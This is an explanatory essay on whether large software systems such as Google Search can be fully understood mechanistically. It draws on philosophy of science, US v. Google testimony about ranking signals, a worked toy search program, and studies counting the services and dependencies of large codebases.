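# Whether large engineered systems such as search engines can be fully understood as mechanisms

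## What full understanding of a system would require

A search engine, such as Google or Microsoft's Bing, finds and ranks web pages that match the words a person types. Probably no one, inside the companies or outside, could say in full how a search engine arrives at its results, even though people built every part of it or set up the process that built it.

People who work on search seem to disagree about how well their systems are understood. Search Engine Roundtable's *Bing* (2019) reports that Frédéric Dubut of the Bing search team wrote in February 2019 that even there "relatively few people" truly understand how core ranking works. In an exchange the site also covered, John Mueller of Google rejected the claim that Google's engineers do not know the exact composition of their algorithm. The site's reporter guessed that no single person knows all of it, but that most engineers can find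 out why a particular query returned the results it did.

All three could be right. Dubut was talking about individuals, Mueller about the engineers as a group and what the algorithm consists of, and the reporter about tracing one result after it has appeared. Whether they disagree depends on what has to be understood and who has to understand it. Both points also matter to the philosophical question of whether a system whose workings people can explain completely is therefore a mere mechanism and not an agent that pursues goals.

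### Mechanisms and opacity

Philosophers of science have a fairly exact idea of what it means to explain a thing by its parts. *Thinking about Mechanisms* (Machamer, Darden and Craver, 2000) defines mechanisms as "entities and activities organized such that they are productive of regular changes" from a starting condition to a finishing one. One of its examples is the change of voltage in a nerve cell. A spreading charge repels a coiled piece of protein, the coil turns, a channel opens, and sodium ions flow in. Explaining this change requires showing how each stage produces the next. A list of the molecules would not be enough, nor would the observation that sodium regularly flows in after the charge spreads. A complete explanation leaves no gap between stages, while a description with black boxes that nobody can yet fill is only a sketch.

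Machamer and colleagues worked from neurobiology and molecular biology and left open how widely their account applies. But they remarked that an algorithm becomes an actual mechanism once somebody writes it in a programming language and runs it on hardware. In software, the entities are components, which are parts with their own jobs, such as programs, tables, servers or trained models. A mechanistic explanation of a software system derives the system's behaviour from its components, what each one does and how they are organised. Full mechanistic understanding means having such an explanation that covers every component and all of the system's behaviour.

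A full understanding of a system can stop above the level of fundamental physics; otherwise, nobody has ever fully understood even a light switch. Explanations bottom out, as Machamer and colleagues put it, at whatever a field treats as unproblematic. Molecular biologists, for example, stop at molecules and chemical bonds and rarely go down to the quantum level. By the same standard, a programmer's explanation can stop at lines of code, ignore the transistors, and still be complete.

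An explanation can also make perfect sense and be false. In 1954 the physicist George Gamow proposed that amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, line up by dropping into holes in the DNA helix. James Watson proposed that the holes were in RNA instead. The idea was easy to follow, but evidence disproved it. An engineer who feels they know how a ranking program works could be wrong in the same way. Engineers can test an explanation by checking whether it predicts the program's actual results.

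Opacity is the usual word for a lack of understanding. Greif, in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency*, points out that some writers use it for a property of the system and others for the situation of the people who face the system. The philosopher Paul Humphreys (2008), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, defines it as a relation between the two. A process is opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all the elements of the process that matter for knowing whether and why its result holds. It is essentially opaque if the person's nature makes such knowledge impossible. The same program can therefore be opaque to a new employee in January but not in June. San Pedro García (2024), in *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity*, argues that opacity comes in degrees. This fits engineering practice better than a yes or no, because someone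 who can follow most of a process is better off than someone who can follow none of it.

### What to understand, and who has to understand it

"Understanding how a system works" combines three separate requirements: listing its parts, specifying its states, and deriving its behaviour from both.

Listing a system's parts requires deciding what counts as a part. *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (Rabiza, 2026) applies the mechanistic account to neural networks, which are programs made of many units that each do simple arithmetic, with connections whose strengths come from training on data. A complete list of these units can still be at the wrong level of detail, because a unit examined alone usually doesn't show what it contributes to the whole. Researchers therefore look for larger patterns to treat as the parts.

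A system has states as well as parts. Principia Cybernetica Web's *State* gives the definition by the cybernetician W. Ross Ashby, in which a system's state at an instant is the set of values that its variables have at that instant. A computer system's internal state is everything it holds at one moment that affects what it does next, including stored tables, half-finished sums and its current place in the program. Its state space is the set of all internal states it could be in, and its reachable states are those it can get to from its starting state. According to Principia Cybernetica Web's *Machine*, the present state of an ideal machine determines the next one. If the machine takes input, the present state and the input together determine the next state.

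Even a perfect record of a system's states may not explain anything. Humphreys quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg on a computer that follows every molecule in a glass of water. The result would be "a mountain of computer tape", with no way to recognise turbulence or temperature in it. Deriving the system's behaviour means working out the facts one wanted to know from its parts and states, even for inputs that nobody has tried.

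We can apply each of these requirements to one person, to an organisation, or to an ideal reasoner with full access and unlimited time and memory. A company might keep an exact inventory of its programs that no employee has read in full. The ideal reasoner could derive any result of a deterministic program by working through the code, but we can infer almost nothing from this about what the company's staff understand.

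Writers disagree about how much the "in principle" case matters. Ashby (1956), in *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, calls a system "very large" when a given observer with given resources cannot observe it completely, control it completely or do the calculations needed to predict it. A volume of gas was very large in this sense for a nineteenth-century physicist who tried to predict its behaviour with Newton's mechanics. But Ashby insists that size alone does not invalidate reasoning about a system's states, and that a theorem about states holds for systems of any size that meet its assumptions. Humphreys objects to appeals to what could be done without practical limits, and calls it a philosophical fantasy to imagine a computer that calculates all the states in no time. He holds that no human or group of humans can in practice reproduce or understand the computations in most simulations.

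These positions are compatible because Ashby's concerns what kind of thing the system is, while Humphreys's concerns whether people understand it. Arguments go wrong when writers switch between these questions without saying so. "Nobody understands the ranking algorithm" may be true of every individual at a company, but when repeated often enough, it starts to suggest that the company doesn't understand it either, or even that something in the machine can't be explained. It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and assume that a system's makers must understand it because it is only code.

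### The algorithm, the code and the run

A skilled person with access to the whole program can still understand it in some ways and not others. Creel (2020), in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, distinguishes three kinds of transparency. Functional transparency is knowledge of the algorithm, the high-level rules by which the system turns input into output. Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code carries out the algorithm. Run transparency is knowledge of the program as it ran on a particular occasion, with particular hardware and data.

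Having one kind of understanding does not guarantee the others. Cosmologists on the Dark Energy Survey understood their model, but when they ran it through two standard software packages and compared the results, they found coding errors that other cosmologists had not known about. Cosmic rays flip bits in the electronics of balloon-borne telescopes, and reading the code would not reveal that this had happened on a given flight. A patient person could trace every unit's response to a picture in a small neural network, and so predict the label the network will give it, yet still not know why the network gets pictures right or how much each unit contributed.

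In earlier work, Humphreys suggested that a computation would become transparent if someone slowed it down until a human could examine each step. Creel objects that examining a long enough program this way would take more than a human lifetime, whatever the program's original speed. Tracing one path would not be enough, because a program would then count as transparent even if the only path anyone could follow led straight to an error message. Nobody could trace every path, since there are infinitely many possible inputs. Creel concludes that transparency requires knowing how the subcomponents relate to one another, because only that knowledge lets a person say how the system will treat a new input.

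This seems right, and it limits what we can conclude from the reporter's remark about Google's engineers. Finding out why one query went wrong is an achievement, but it is knowledge of only one run. Creel does accept that for some programs, the only way to learn the output is to complete the computation.

### A search program over three pages

Suppose the whole web consisted of three pages. Page 1 reads "black coffee", page 2 "green tea and black tea", and page 3 "tea with milk". A small search program covers them and accepts queries of exactly two words. It has four components:

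- An index, which is a table of how often each word occurs on each page.
- A splitter, which cuts the query into its two words and replaces any word missing from the index with a blank.
- A scorer, which keeps a running total for each page, looks up the words one at a time and adds their counts. A blank adds nothing.
- A sorter, which prints the pages from the highest total to the lowest, puts the lower-numbered page first in a tie, and then clears the totals.

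The total is the program's only signal, a signal being a number that a search engine computes about a page, or about a page and a query, and uses for ranking. Real engines still use the words on a page: they supply one of the three fundamental signals that a Google engineer described in the U.S. Department of Justice's *February 18, 2025 Call with Google Engineer HJ Kim* (2025), a court exhibit. The index looks like this:

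| Word | Page 1 | Page 2 | Page 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| and | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| black | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| coffee | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| green | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| milk | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| tea | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| with | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Since the index never changes, the program's state at any moment consists of the words that still have to be looked up, the three totals, and which component acts next. The idle program has one state. Each query word can be any of the seven words in the index or a blank, so after the splitter has acted there are 8 × 8 = 64 possible states. After the first lookup, one word remains, with eight possibilities, and the totals equal the counts for the word already looked up. There are only six different sets of counts, because "and" and "green" have the same row, as do "milk" and "with". That makes 8 × 6 = 48 states. After the second lookup, no words remain, and the totals are the sum of two rows,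 which has 20 possible values. The program therefore has 1 + 64 + 48 + 20 = 133 reachable states.

For the query "black tea", the splitter passes on "black" and "tea", and the page totals start at 0, 0, 0. Looking up "black" changes them to 1, 1, 0. Looking up "tea" adds 0, 2, 1, which brings them to 1, 3, 1. The sorter puts page 2 first, then page 1, then page 3. Someone who knew only that the program counts words could not have derived that page 1 comes before page 3, because the two pages tie and their order depends on the tie rule.

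One person could work out all 64 cases in an afternoon, but would not need to. Addition gives the same sum in either order, so anyone who knows how the components fit together can conclude, without a second trace, that "tea black" must produce the same list as "black tea". The algorithm and the code are both transparent here, and so is the run as long as the hardware works correctly. If a stray particle flipped one bit in the index and turned the 2 for "tea" into a 0, the totals would all be 1 and page 1 would come out on top, even though the algorithm and the code had not changed.

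### Where a real search engine departs from the example

The list of parts gets much longer, and some of them are learned components, usually neural networks, whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from a programmer's instructions. Naming such a component does not explain what its inner units do.

The index also changes, and it is only one of the things the system stores. *How Google Search and ranking works, according to Google's Pandu Nayak* reports that Navboost, a Google system that uses clicks, retains those from the past 13 months. Clicks from last winter are therefore part of the state that shapes today's results. The query alone does not determine those results. Google's guide to its ranking systems explains that a search for "earthquake" might ordinarily bring up material on preparation, but news if an earthquake has just happened.

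Nobody can derive a real search engine's behaviour by working through all the cases in an afternoon. Google receives billions of queries a day, and Fox News' *Google Search's secret strategy* reports that 15 percent of them have never been asked before, so even a complete log of past queries and answers would leave gaps. The components of a real engine are also the work of many teams, whereas one reader can hold the small program's four components in mind.

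## How a search engine answers a query and what its engineers can explain

Much of what outsiders know about how Google Search works internally comes from United States v. Google, a lawsuit in which the U.S. government and a group of states accused the company of illegally protecting a monopoly in search. Pandu Nayak, the vice president in charge of the team that ranks results, explained the system to the judge on 18 October 2023. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Transcript of Bench Trial, Day 24* (2023) records the morning session. Nayak was Google's own witness, but he testified under oath and the government's lawyers could question him.

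Someone who types "can you get medicine for someone pharmacy" probably wants to pick up another person's prescription.

### From the web to ten links

Long before anyone types a query, Google uses a crawler, a program that fetches pages, to collect material from the web, which Nayak put at trillions of pages. A lot of it is spam, so Google has to choose what to keep. It also has to estimate how often each page changes. CNN's home page changes every 15 minutes or so, while a blog post from 2004 may never change again. The crawler also has to limit its requests to avoid overwhelming the sites it visits.

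Google keeps hundreds of billions of pages. In the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Transcript of Bench Trial* (2023), a government lawyer cross-examining Nayak put the figure at about 400 billion documents in 2020. Nayak replied that he didn't know the specific number, "but maybe". The number has sometimes gone down because pages got bigger and Google was storing more information about each one.

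These pages go into an inverted index, which works like the index at the back of a book. For every word, it has a list of the pages where that word occurs, called a postings list. To answer a query, Google goes through the lists for the query's words and keeps the pages that are on all of them. In the three-page web of the previous section, the list for "black" holds pages 1 and 2 and the list for "tea" holds pages 2 and 3, so only page 2 is kept. The small program in that section printed all three pages.

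Real postings lists are too long to read to the end, since even a simple query can match 10 million pages. Google therefore sorts the index so that pages likely to be good come early. In the past it has used PageRank, a score based on the links between pages, to do this. Google stops reading the lists once it has found tens of thousands of pages, so it can miss a useful page further down before any ranking program has scored it.

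Google expands and splits up queries, so pages don't have to match the typed words exactly. In a demonstration from the U.S. Department of Justice's *January 31, 2025 Call with Google Engineer Pandu Nayak* (2025), "umass" became "University of Massachusetts". Other techniques fetch businesses near the searcher. RankEmbed, a learned component, places queries and pages as points in the same mathematical space and adds a few pages whose points are close to the query's.

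Next, a set of scoring functions that take fairly little compute cuts the tens of thousands of pages to several hundred. They use signals for how well a page fits the words of the query, how reliable it is, where the searcher is, and what earlier searchers clicked on.

The clicks come from Navboost, which Google has had since about 2005. It is essentially a large table of queries and pages, with counts of what users did with each page after each query. Until 2017 it covered the previous 18 months, and it now covers 13. Nayak said that the change did not meaningfully affect search quality. Navboost keeps separate data for different places and for phones and desktops, because the same query can mean different things depending on where the user is and which device they use. An internal Google newsletter from 2014 gave the example of "Norton Pub", which desktop users typed to find a publishing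 company and phone users typed to find a pub. The phone data favoured a pub in Rochester, New York, which was not useful to people who lived elsewhere.

The government's lawyer kept describing Navboost as the component that narrows the set of candidate pages, and Nayak kept objecting that it was one factor among many. Plenty of pages have no clicks, and a page can't get any until another part of the system has shown it to users.

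Google runs the programs that need the most computing power only on the few pages that are left. RankBrain, a neural network that Google introduced in 2015, processes only the top 20 or 30 and may adjust their scores. Running it on hundreds or thousands would take too much computing power. Before Google launched DeepRank, a later network, the pharmacy query returned a decent page about filling prescriptions. With DeepRank, it returned a page from the U.S. health department about whether a friend or relative can collect a patient's medicine.

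Once the web results have their final scores and order, a component called Tangram assembles the rest of the page, such as maps and information panels, which have their own scores. One of its inputs is Glue, the version of Navboost for everything on the page that isn't a web result. The whole process, from the index to the ten links, has to happen in a fraction of a second.

### How the signals combine

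Nayak gave two counts of Google's signals on the same day, several hundred in the morning and "maybe over a hundred" in the afternoon. According to the 2025 notes, Google has over 100 raw signals, which it combines into a smaller number of top-level ones. One top-level signal, topicality, measures how relevant a page is to the query. It combines at least the links that point to the page, the words on it, and clicks.

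According to the notes from the U.S. Department of Justice, Google computes a top-level signal by taking the logarithm of each raw signal, multiplying it by a weight and adding up the results. The notes also describe each signal's effect on ranking as monotonic, meaning more of the signal always pushes a page in the same direction.

The public version of the notes contains no weights, so the numbers here are invented. Suppose that there are only two raw signals, one for word match and one for links, and that

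score = 3 × log₂(word match) + 2 × log₂(links).

Page A has the better text and page B has more links.

| | Word match | Links | Points from word match | Points from links | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Page A | 8 | 4 | 9 | 4 | 13 |
| Page B | 2 | 16 | 3 | 8 | 11 |
| A minus B | | | +6 | −4 | +2 |

Page A outscores page B by 2 points. It scores 6 points more for its text and 4 fewer for its links, which accounts for the whole difference. An engineer can also calculate how much would have to change to erase that lead. Doubling a raw signal always adds the same number of points, whatever its starting value, and doubling page B's links would add 2 points and produce a tie.

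The split is exact only because the formula is a sum. If the formula instead multiplied the two raw signals, a page with values 3 and 3 would beat a page with values 1 and 1 by 9 to 1. Raising the losing page's first value to 3 would add 2 points to its score, and then raising the second would add 6. In the opposite order, the second value would account for 2 points and the first for 6, so there would be no single right answer to how much each contributed. Taking logarithms removes this particular problem, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms.

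Google has a tool that does this kind of comparison for real results. On the 2025 call with the expert witness James Allan, Nayak typed "james allan umass" into Google and opened an internal debugging window. The window showed how the system had expanded the query. It also showed a table of the ten links, with each one's score on every top-level signal and its total score, called "Final IR". Nayak could also pick any two links and see where their scores differed.

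If Google adds the top-level signals together to get the final score, the differences in that window add up exactly to the gap between two real results, as they do for pages A and B. If Google combines the signals another way, an engineer can still see which signals favour which page, but may not be able to say how many points of the gap each one explains. The notes give the linear formula for each top-level signal, but the court's redactions hide much of how Google combines those signals into the final score.

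The outputs of neural networks go into the same sum. Nayak told the judge that Google had not turned ranking over to deep learning, which is machine learning with many-layered neural networks. Google balanced the outputs of deep learning, as "additional signals", against the others, which left the company with "a modicum of control". An engineer can see how much DeepRank helped a page, but the same window does not show why DeepRank rated the page highly. Nayak accepted the description of the network as a black box.

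An exact breakdown of the score difference between two pages doesn't show how important a signal is overall. The judge asked Nayak whether Navboost was in the top 10 percent of signals, the top 25 percent or the top half, and Nayak couldn't rank it. He said it was hard to know what turning off the index would mean. He wasn't necessarily evading the question, because a signal's contribution depends on which pages are being compared. In the example, links lowered page A's score by 4 points relative to page B's, but they would make no difference between page A and a page with the same number of links.

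### Why Google built its signals by hand

Hyung-Jin Kim is an engineer who spent years on Navboost and started Google's page quality team. According to U.S. Department of Justice notes of another call, in February 2025, he said that almost every signal apart from RankBrain and DeepRank is hand-crafted, so that "if anything breaks Google knows what to fix".

The word "hand-crafted" covers more than it might seem to. Kim's engineers look at data, choose a type of curve, often a sigmoid, and work out where its threshold should be. A sigmoid is an S-shaped curve such as

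s(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(x − t))),

where t is the threshold and k sets how steeply the curve rises. With t = 10 and k = 1, a raw value of 6 gives about 0.02, a value of 10 gives 0.5 and a value of 14 gives about 0.98. Beyond that hardly anything changes, so a website owner who pushes the raw value up to 1,000 gains almost nothing. In the extreme case an engineer picks the midpoint by eye. For most signals, though, Google runs a regression, a statistical method that finds the numbers that best fit the data, on material such as page content, clicks and the judgements of paid raters.

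Engineers fit many of the numbers in a hand-crafted signal to data. But they choose the shape of the curve themselves, there are few numbers to set, and they can change one end of the curve if they dislike what it does there. Kim said that Google had done this after bad publicity about particular results.

Kim contrasted this with Microsoft, which he said builds very complex systems with machine learning, so its engineers have trouble knowing where to look when something fails. He said deep learning had made this worse, and he called Google's approach a big advantage over Bing. I would discount his account somewhat, because he was talking about a competitor and nothing else in the record does much to support it. When the government's lawyer asked Nayak about the details of Microsoft's ranking system, he said he could only "hazard a guess". Dubut's remark that relatively few people understand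 Bing's core ranking is consistent with Kim's account, but it would apply to almost any large system.

Google has preferred hand-made ranking since long before the lawsuit. Nayak, who joined in 2004, testified that for the first decade or so the company held a "deeply philosophical position" that its engineers must understand in detail how their systems work. They wrote the ranking functions themselves because things "reliably" went wrong, and someone then had to find the part of the system that caused the problem. But they let machine learning set some of the numbers in those functions.

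*Machines versus humans at Google*, a blog post by glinden (2008), quotes the investor Anand Rajaraman relaying a conversation with Peter Norvig, then Google's director of research. By this third-hand account, Google's best learned model had become as good as the hand-tuned formula on the company's own quality measures, and sometimes better, but Google still used the formula. Norvig suggested two reasons. One was hubris, since the people who had written the formula believed they could beat a machine. The other was a worry that a learned model might make catastrophic errors on searches unlike any in its training data.

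That worry differs slightly from Kim's, which was about being able to repair the system after a failure. The search team of 2008 wanted to avoid failures that nobody had foreseen. A formula with a few smooth curves helps with both, because its output can't be very strange between the cases the engineers have checked.

Amit Singhal, who ran Google Search until February 2016, had similar doubts. The Christian Science Monitor's *After losing a pioneering leader, where is Google's AI search going?* reports that Singhal approved RankBrain but hesitated to use machine learning more widely, because it could be unpredictable and its workings were hard to see. This caution risked giving up better results, since RankBrain had already scored 10 percent higher than Google's engineers at ranking pages. Nayak later called its launch the biggest single improvement in search quality he could remember. Singhal's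 successor, John Giannandrea, had a background in machine learning.

### Notes from one side of a lawsuit

The two sets of call notes need more caution than the testimony because they are summaries and nobody on the calls was under oath. Google's outside lawyers took part in both calls, along with consultants and Allan, and a Google in-house lawyer joined Kim's call. By 2025 Google had lost the main case and was opposing proposals that would make it share search data with competitors.

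Both sets of notes repeatedly include the argument that Google's signals took years of difficult work and that a competitor with the right data could copy them easily. That gave everyone on the calls a reason to stress how much of the ranking was built by people and how simple the finished signals were. The notes also seem to conflict with the testimony in places. For example, Nayak said in court that RankEmbed was particularly helpful for rare queries, but according to the 2025 notes it can perform poorly on them. Both could be true if RankEmbed finds good pages for some rare queries and fails on others, but each claim suited the point Google was making at the time.

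Still, two sources besides the notes describe the preference for hand-crafting. Nayak testified to it in 2023, and Norvig gave his account twelve years before the government sued. There is less evidence for Kim's further statement that Google wants its signals to be "fully transparent".

### What "fully transparent" covers

Kim explained the phrase by saying engineers need to troubleshoot and improve the signals. The debugging window supports this, because someone who sees a bad result can use it to find the signals that put it there, then change one of them. In Creel's terms, this is transparency of a particular run, combined with the knowledge of the code needed to make a repair.

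It is easier to find a change that fixes one query than to predict how that change will affect others. Suppose that page B should have ranked above page A, and that an engineer fixes this by raising the weight on links from 2 to 4, so that page A scores 17 and page B scores 19. For another query, page C has a word match of 16 and a link value of 2, while page D has a word match of 4 and a link value of 8. Page C rightly won by 14 to 12 under the old weights, but it loses by 16 to 18 under the new ones.

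No choice of weights can put B above A without also putting D above C. In both comparisons, one page has four times the word match of the other and a quarter of the links, and logarithms turn equal ratios into equal differences. The engineer has to change the shape of one of the curves or find a new signal that distinguishes the two cases.

Google has had to do this on a large scale. One of its signals judged a page's quality partly by how many other pages linked to it. Content farms, websites that published thousands of cheap articles to attract searchers and show them advertisements, exploited that signal. Kim recalled that the farms paid students 50 cents an article. Google's engineers could presumably see why these pages ranked well, but they had to develop new quality signals to deal with them.

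A signal can be easy to understand and still behave in a way its engineers didn't expect. An early one divided the number of clicks on a link by the number of times Google had shown it. Suppose two equally good pages each appear 100 times, and the one in first place gets 30 clicks while the one in second place gets 10, because people tend to click on whatever is at the top. The signal gives them 0.3 and 0.1, which keeps the first page first and brings it still more clicks. The problem comes from this feedback between the ranking and its users, even though the arithmetic is simple. One remedy is to divide each rate by the usual rate for that position, which gives both pages a 1. A Google engineer developed a version that allowed for position.

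This is why Google tests changes instead of relying on its engineers' predictions. An engineer with an idea runs it on a stored set of perhaps 15,000 queries. The roughly 16,000 raters Google employs around the world have already judged many of the results, and they judge any new ones. Their judgements produce a score from 0 to 100 for how well the results satisfy people's needs. For scale, Nayak said that removing Wikipedia from the index would lower the score by about half a point. A chart at the trial listed 616,386 such experiments. In the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia transcript, Nayak explains that there were so many because they were easy: "You just run it on your machine, you get a new ranking."

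These experiments show engineers what ranking a change produces and whether people are better off with it. The new ranking follows from the program and its data, but engineers have to run the program to find it because they can't work it out in their heads. Even complete knowledge of the code wouldn't tell them whether people are better off, so it would be unfair to count all 616,386 experiments as evidence that Google doesn't understand its own system.

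The window also leaves out some of what the system does. According to the notes, it compares links that made it onto the results page. If a good page is missing because the crawler skipped it or because the search stopped too early in the postings lists, the page has no score to break down, and an engineer has to look elsewhere for the cause. Ranking signals also don't explain why a query is slow. In 2017 Google staff found that the query "San Diego to LAX train" took 3.69 seconds on Google and 565 milliseconds on Bing. Nayak said it looked like an outright bug and that he didn't know exactly what had happened.

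Google's own argument against sharing data shows how different predicting search results can be from explaining them. According to the 2025 notes, a competitor could get close to Google's rankings without its signals by training a neural network to imitate the results. That network might predict Google's next results page better than any Google engineer could, yet contain none of Google's signals in a form that anyone could read. Google's engineers, on the other hand, can explain many results that they would not have predicted.

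### Language models and the search stack

Google has been rebuilding the system described above. In January 2025, Nayak said that the company was rethinking its search stack, the whole chain of programs from retrieval to the results page, "from the ground-up", with large language models in a more prominent role. Computing time was one constraint, as it had been for years. PPC Land's *Google's Liz Reid on why search won't die when AI answers everything* reports that Google at first used BERT, an early language model, mainly for ranking rather than in what users saw, because of delay and not a lack of capability.

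By 2026 users could see the change. In May, GBH's *Ask AI or just Google it* (2026) reported that Google was merging AI with traditional web search behind a redesigned search box. In November, *Google's Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (Haynes, 2026) concluded from the call that traditional search was becoming one product with AI Overviews, which are summaries above the links, and AI Mode, where a language model answers in conversation. Later that month, *Google Search gets a major upgrade with Gemini 4 Hydrogen* (Stein, 2026) announced that Google was bringing a new language model to Search worldwide, and *Google Search gets major upgrade with Gemini 4 Hydrogen* (Schwartz, 2026) reported that the model was running in AI Mode.

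The older ranking is still in use. Liz Reid, who oversees search at Google, told Tech Brew in 2026 that AI Overviews and AI Mode "make use of those underlying search ranking systems" so that the best sites go into the answers. Her remark doesn't show how much of that ranking is still hand-crafted. Even if nearly all of it is, splitting the scores into their parts could only explain why certain pages reached the language model. An engineer would need another method to explain the sentences the model wrote from them.

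## Counting the parts of very large software

The small program that searches three pages had four components, but there are other ways to count its parts. Its index alone holds 21 numbers, and changing any of them can alter a ranking. A programmer might count lines of code instead, and someone buying the hardware would count one computer.

The choice of what to count as a part can change the total by a factor of thousands in a very large system, though it hardly matters in a program that fits on a page.

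### Lines, files, services and copies

*Why Google Stores Billions of Lines of Code in a Single Repository* (Potvin and Levenberg, 2016) describes the shared code store that 95 percent of Google's software developers then used. Its figures date from January 2015 and cover most of Google's products, with no separate count for search.

Large web companies often divide their software into services, which are programs that do jobs for other programs in response to requests sent over a network. A busy service runs as many copies at once. Huye, Shkuro and Sambasivan (2023), in *Lifting the veil on Meta’s microservice architecture*, counted the services at Meta, the owner of Facebook, using logs that cover every service the company had deployed. Winchester, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Complexity at Scale*, used two weeks of recorded requests between services at Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce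 company.

| System | Unit | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Google's main repository, January 2015 | Files of every kind, including old copies and data | about 1 billion |
| | Source files | 9 million |
| | Lines of code | about 2 billion |
| Meta, 21 December 2022 | Services | 18,500 |
| | Running copies | over 12 million |
| Alibaba, 14 days in 2022 | Services | 64,751 |
| | Running copies | 1,866,091 |

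Someone who read Google's two billion lines at one line per second, without sleeping, would need 63 years.

Alibaba has more than three times as many services as Meta but less than a sixth as many running copies of them, so either company's system could count as the larger one. Winchester and colleagues suggest that Alibaba may divide its software into smaller pieces. The number of copies also differs from the number of machines, since a machine at Alibaba ran 15 copies on average.

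Even a count of services at one company depends on how its engineers assign service names. About 11,100 of Meta's 18,500 services come from two machine-learning platforms. One hosts trained models and gives each its own service name, so it looks like thousands of services. The other schedules training jobs and looks like a single service with over 270,000 copies. Without these two platforms, the median number of copies per service falls from 34 to 8, while the mean rises from 668 to 1,504. Huye and colleagues had no systematic way to find such cases, so there may be others among the remaining 7,400. The remaining services include the program that handles most incoming requests, which accepts 11,359 kinds of request, whereas the median service accepts one or two.

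Counting what a system can do is no easier. Alibaba labels each request in its records with the function it serves, such as searching for a product. The records contain 166,093,303 different labels, but about 96 percent occur only once, and many seem to be different names for the same function. Winchester and colleagues grouped labels whose requests relied on the same services and found a potential 1.2 million functions, although only 8,591 services received requests from outside.

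At Google, even "the index" is ambiguous. In U.S. Department of Justice notes of a call with Hyung-Jin Kim, he uses the word only for the index behind the ten links in search results. Google has separate indexes for other material, such as feeds from Twitter and the department store Macy's.

Trained models and configuration are also parts of a large system, though they are neither programs nor data in the usual sense. Sculley, Holt and colleagues describe Google's experience of maintaining software that includes such models in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015). A mature system may run dozens or hundreds of models, and its configuration, the settings that tell the programs which data and options to use, can have far more lines than the code. A setting might record that a certain input was logged incorrectly for three days in September. Anyone who left that setting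 out of the parts list could not explain what the model had learned from those days.

### How lists go out of date and miss parts

Even if Google settled on a unit and made a complete list of its code, the list would be out of date almost at once. On a typical workday in 2015, its developers made 16,000 changes to the repository and automated systems made another 24,000, or about one change every two seconds around the clock. But only a small part of the list would be wrong, since developers changed some 15 million lines a week, less than 1 percent of the total, though that figure leaves out the automated changes.

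How quickly a list of services goes out of date depends on the kind of service. Over 22 months, Meta introduced 180,000 new service names, and 89.7 percent of them later disappeared. Most of this turnover came from models hosted on the two machine-learning platforms. More than half of the services from those platforms lasted less than a week, compared with 7.7 percent of ordinary services. Forty percent of the ordinary services existed for the whole period, so a list of them would have stayed useful for much longer.

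Even a current list of code may not show which code is running. When Google's developers replace a feature, they often keep the old code beside the new and use a setting to choose between them. They can also compare the two versions by giving them to different users. Search Engine Land's *Inside Google’s secret search systems* reports on a list of nearly 1,200 Google experiments, over 800 of them active in June 2025. Two people who type the same query at the same moment may therefore be using different components.

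Other parts never make it onto the list. Sculley and colleagues describe undeclared consumers, which are programs that use a model's output without the knowledge of the people who run the model. It can happen very easily:

1. One team's model writes its predictions to a log file.
2. An engineer on another team, perhaps close to a deadline, finds the file and feeds the numbers into a second program.
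3. The first team improves its model, and the second program starts to behave differently.

The first team has no record of the second program, and an ordinary code scan may not reveal the connection. Compilers and similar tools can trace when one program calls another's code, but in 2015 engineers had far fewer tools for tracing data. Sculley and colleagues imagine a shop that switches to new product numbers while one of its models still reads both the old numbers and the new. A year later, someone deletes the code that fills in the old numbers. That code could look unused to anyone who checked only which programs called it.

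Two programs can affect each other without sharing any data directly. If one program chooses the products on a web page and another chooses the reviews, better reviews change what people click on, and those clicks may change which products appear. No list of files or network calls would include this connection, because it depends on how shoppers behave.

Libraries, which are packages of ready-made code, bring in parts that the programmers never chose. If a program uses library A, which uses B, which uses C, the program's own list of requirements includes only A. A tool needs the version of A to find B, because another version might use different libraries, and it then needs the version of B to find C. *Beyond Compliance* (2026) examined the library lists that the code-hosting site GitHub generates for 10,000 projects. These lists included a library's dependencies only when they also gave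 that library's version.

Such a list is called a software bill of materials. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act requires software products on the EU market to have one by December 2027. *Mind the Gap* (Prado, Boinot and colleagues, 2026) tested three widely used tools that produce these lists. For 2,050 projects in the programming language JavaScript and 1,276 in Rust, the researchers generated lockfiles, which record the exact version of every library a project needs, directly or indirectly. They then measured how much of each lockfile the tools reported.

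| Tool | JavaScript | Rust |
|---|---|---|
| Syft | 43.78% | 100% |
| Trivy | 32.71% | 83.85% |
| cdxgen | 98.72–99.91% | 99.34–100% |

When the researchers removed the lockfiles, Syft and Trivy produced empty lists. Most of the disagreements between the tools were systematic and came from different assumptions about what belongs on the list. For example, a lockfile includes libraries that only the developers need, and someone has to decide whether those are parts of the product. Prado and colleagues conclude that better programming alone can't remove many of the differences and that the standards need clearer rules. This is another case of the problem of units, and it will soon have legal consequences.

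The details on these lists can be worse than the coverage. *A Large Scale Empirical Analysis on the Adherence Gap* (2026) found that every tool it tested was less than 20 percent accurate in identifying a library's supplier and licence. The projects' own records were often incomplete, which left the tools with little information to use.

Finally, some parts belong to someone else. Google's engineers can list the Macy's feed and the program that reads it, but Macy's may have sole control of the programs that produce the feed. Even within Google, the boundary is hard to draw. Potvin and Levenberg report that the Chrome and Android teams kept code outside the main repository, with Android's spread over more than 800 repositories. Yet according to the notes of Kim's call, a popularity signal uses data from Chrome, so someone tracing that signal to its source might have to look outside the main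 repository.

### What an automatic inventory can do

Google is better placed to count the parts of its software than most of the projects in these studies, even though nobody has read all two billion lines of it. Nearly all the code is in one repository, which normally holds only one version of any outside library, so tools rarely have to guess which version a program uses. According to Potvin and Levenberg, the repository captures all dependency information, and engineers can prove that no program still calls an old function before they delete it. One tool finds code that no program can ever reach.

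That proof covers calls between programs, so it would not have helped the shop with the old product numbers. Sculley and colleagues describe a system for data in which engineers label every data source and every model input. Automated checks can follow the whole chain of dependencies if the labels are there.

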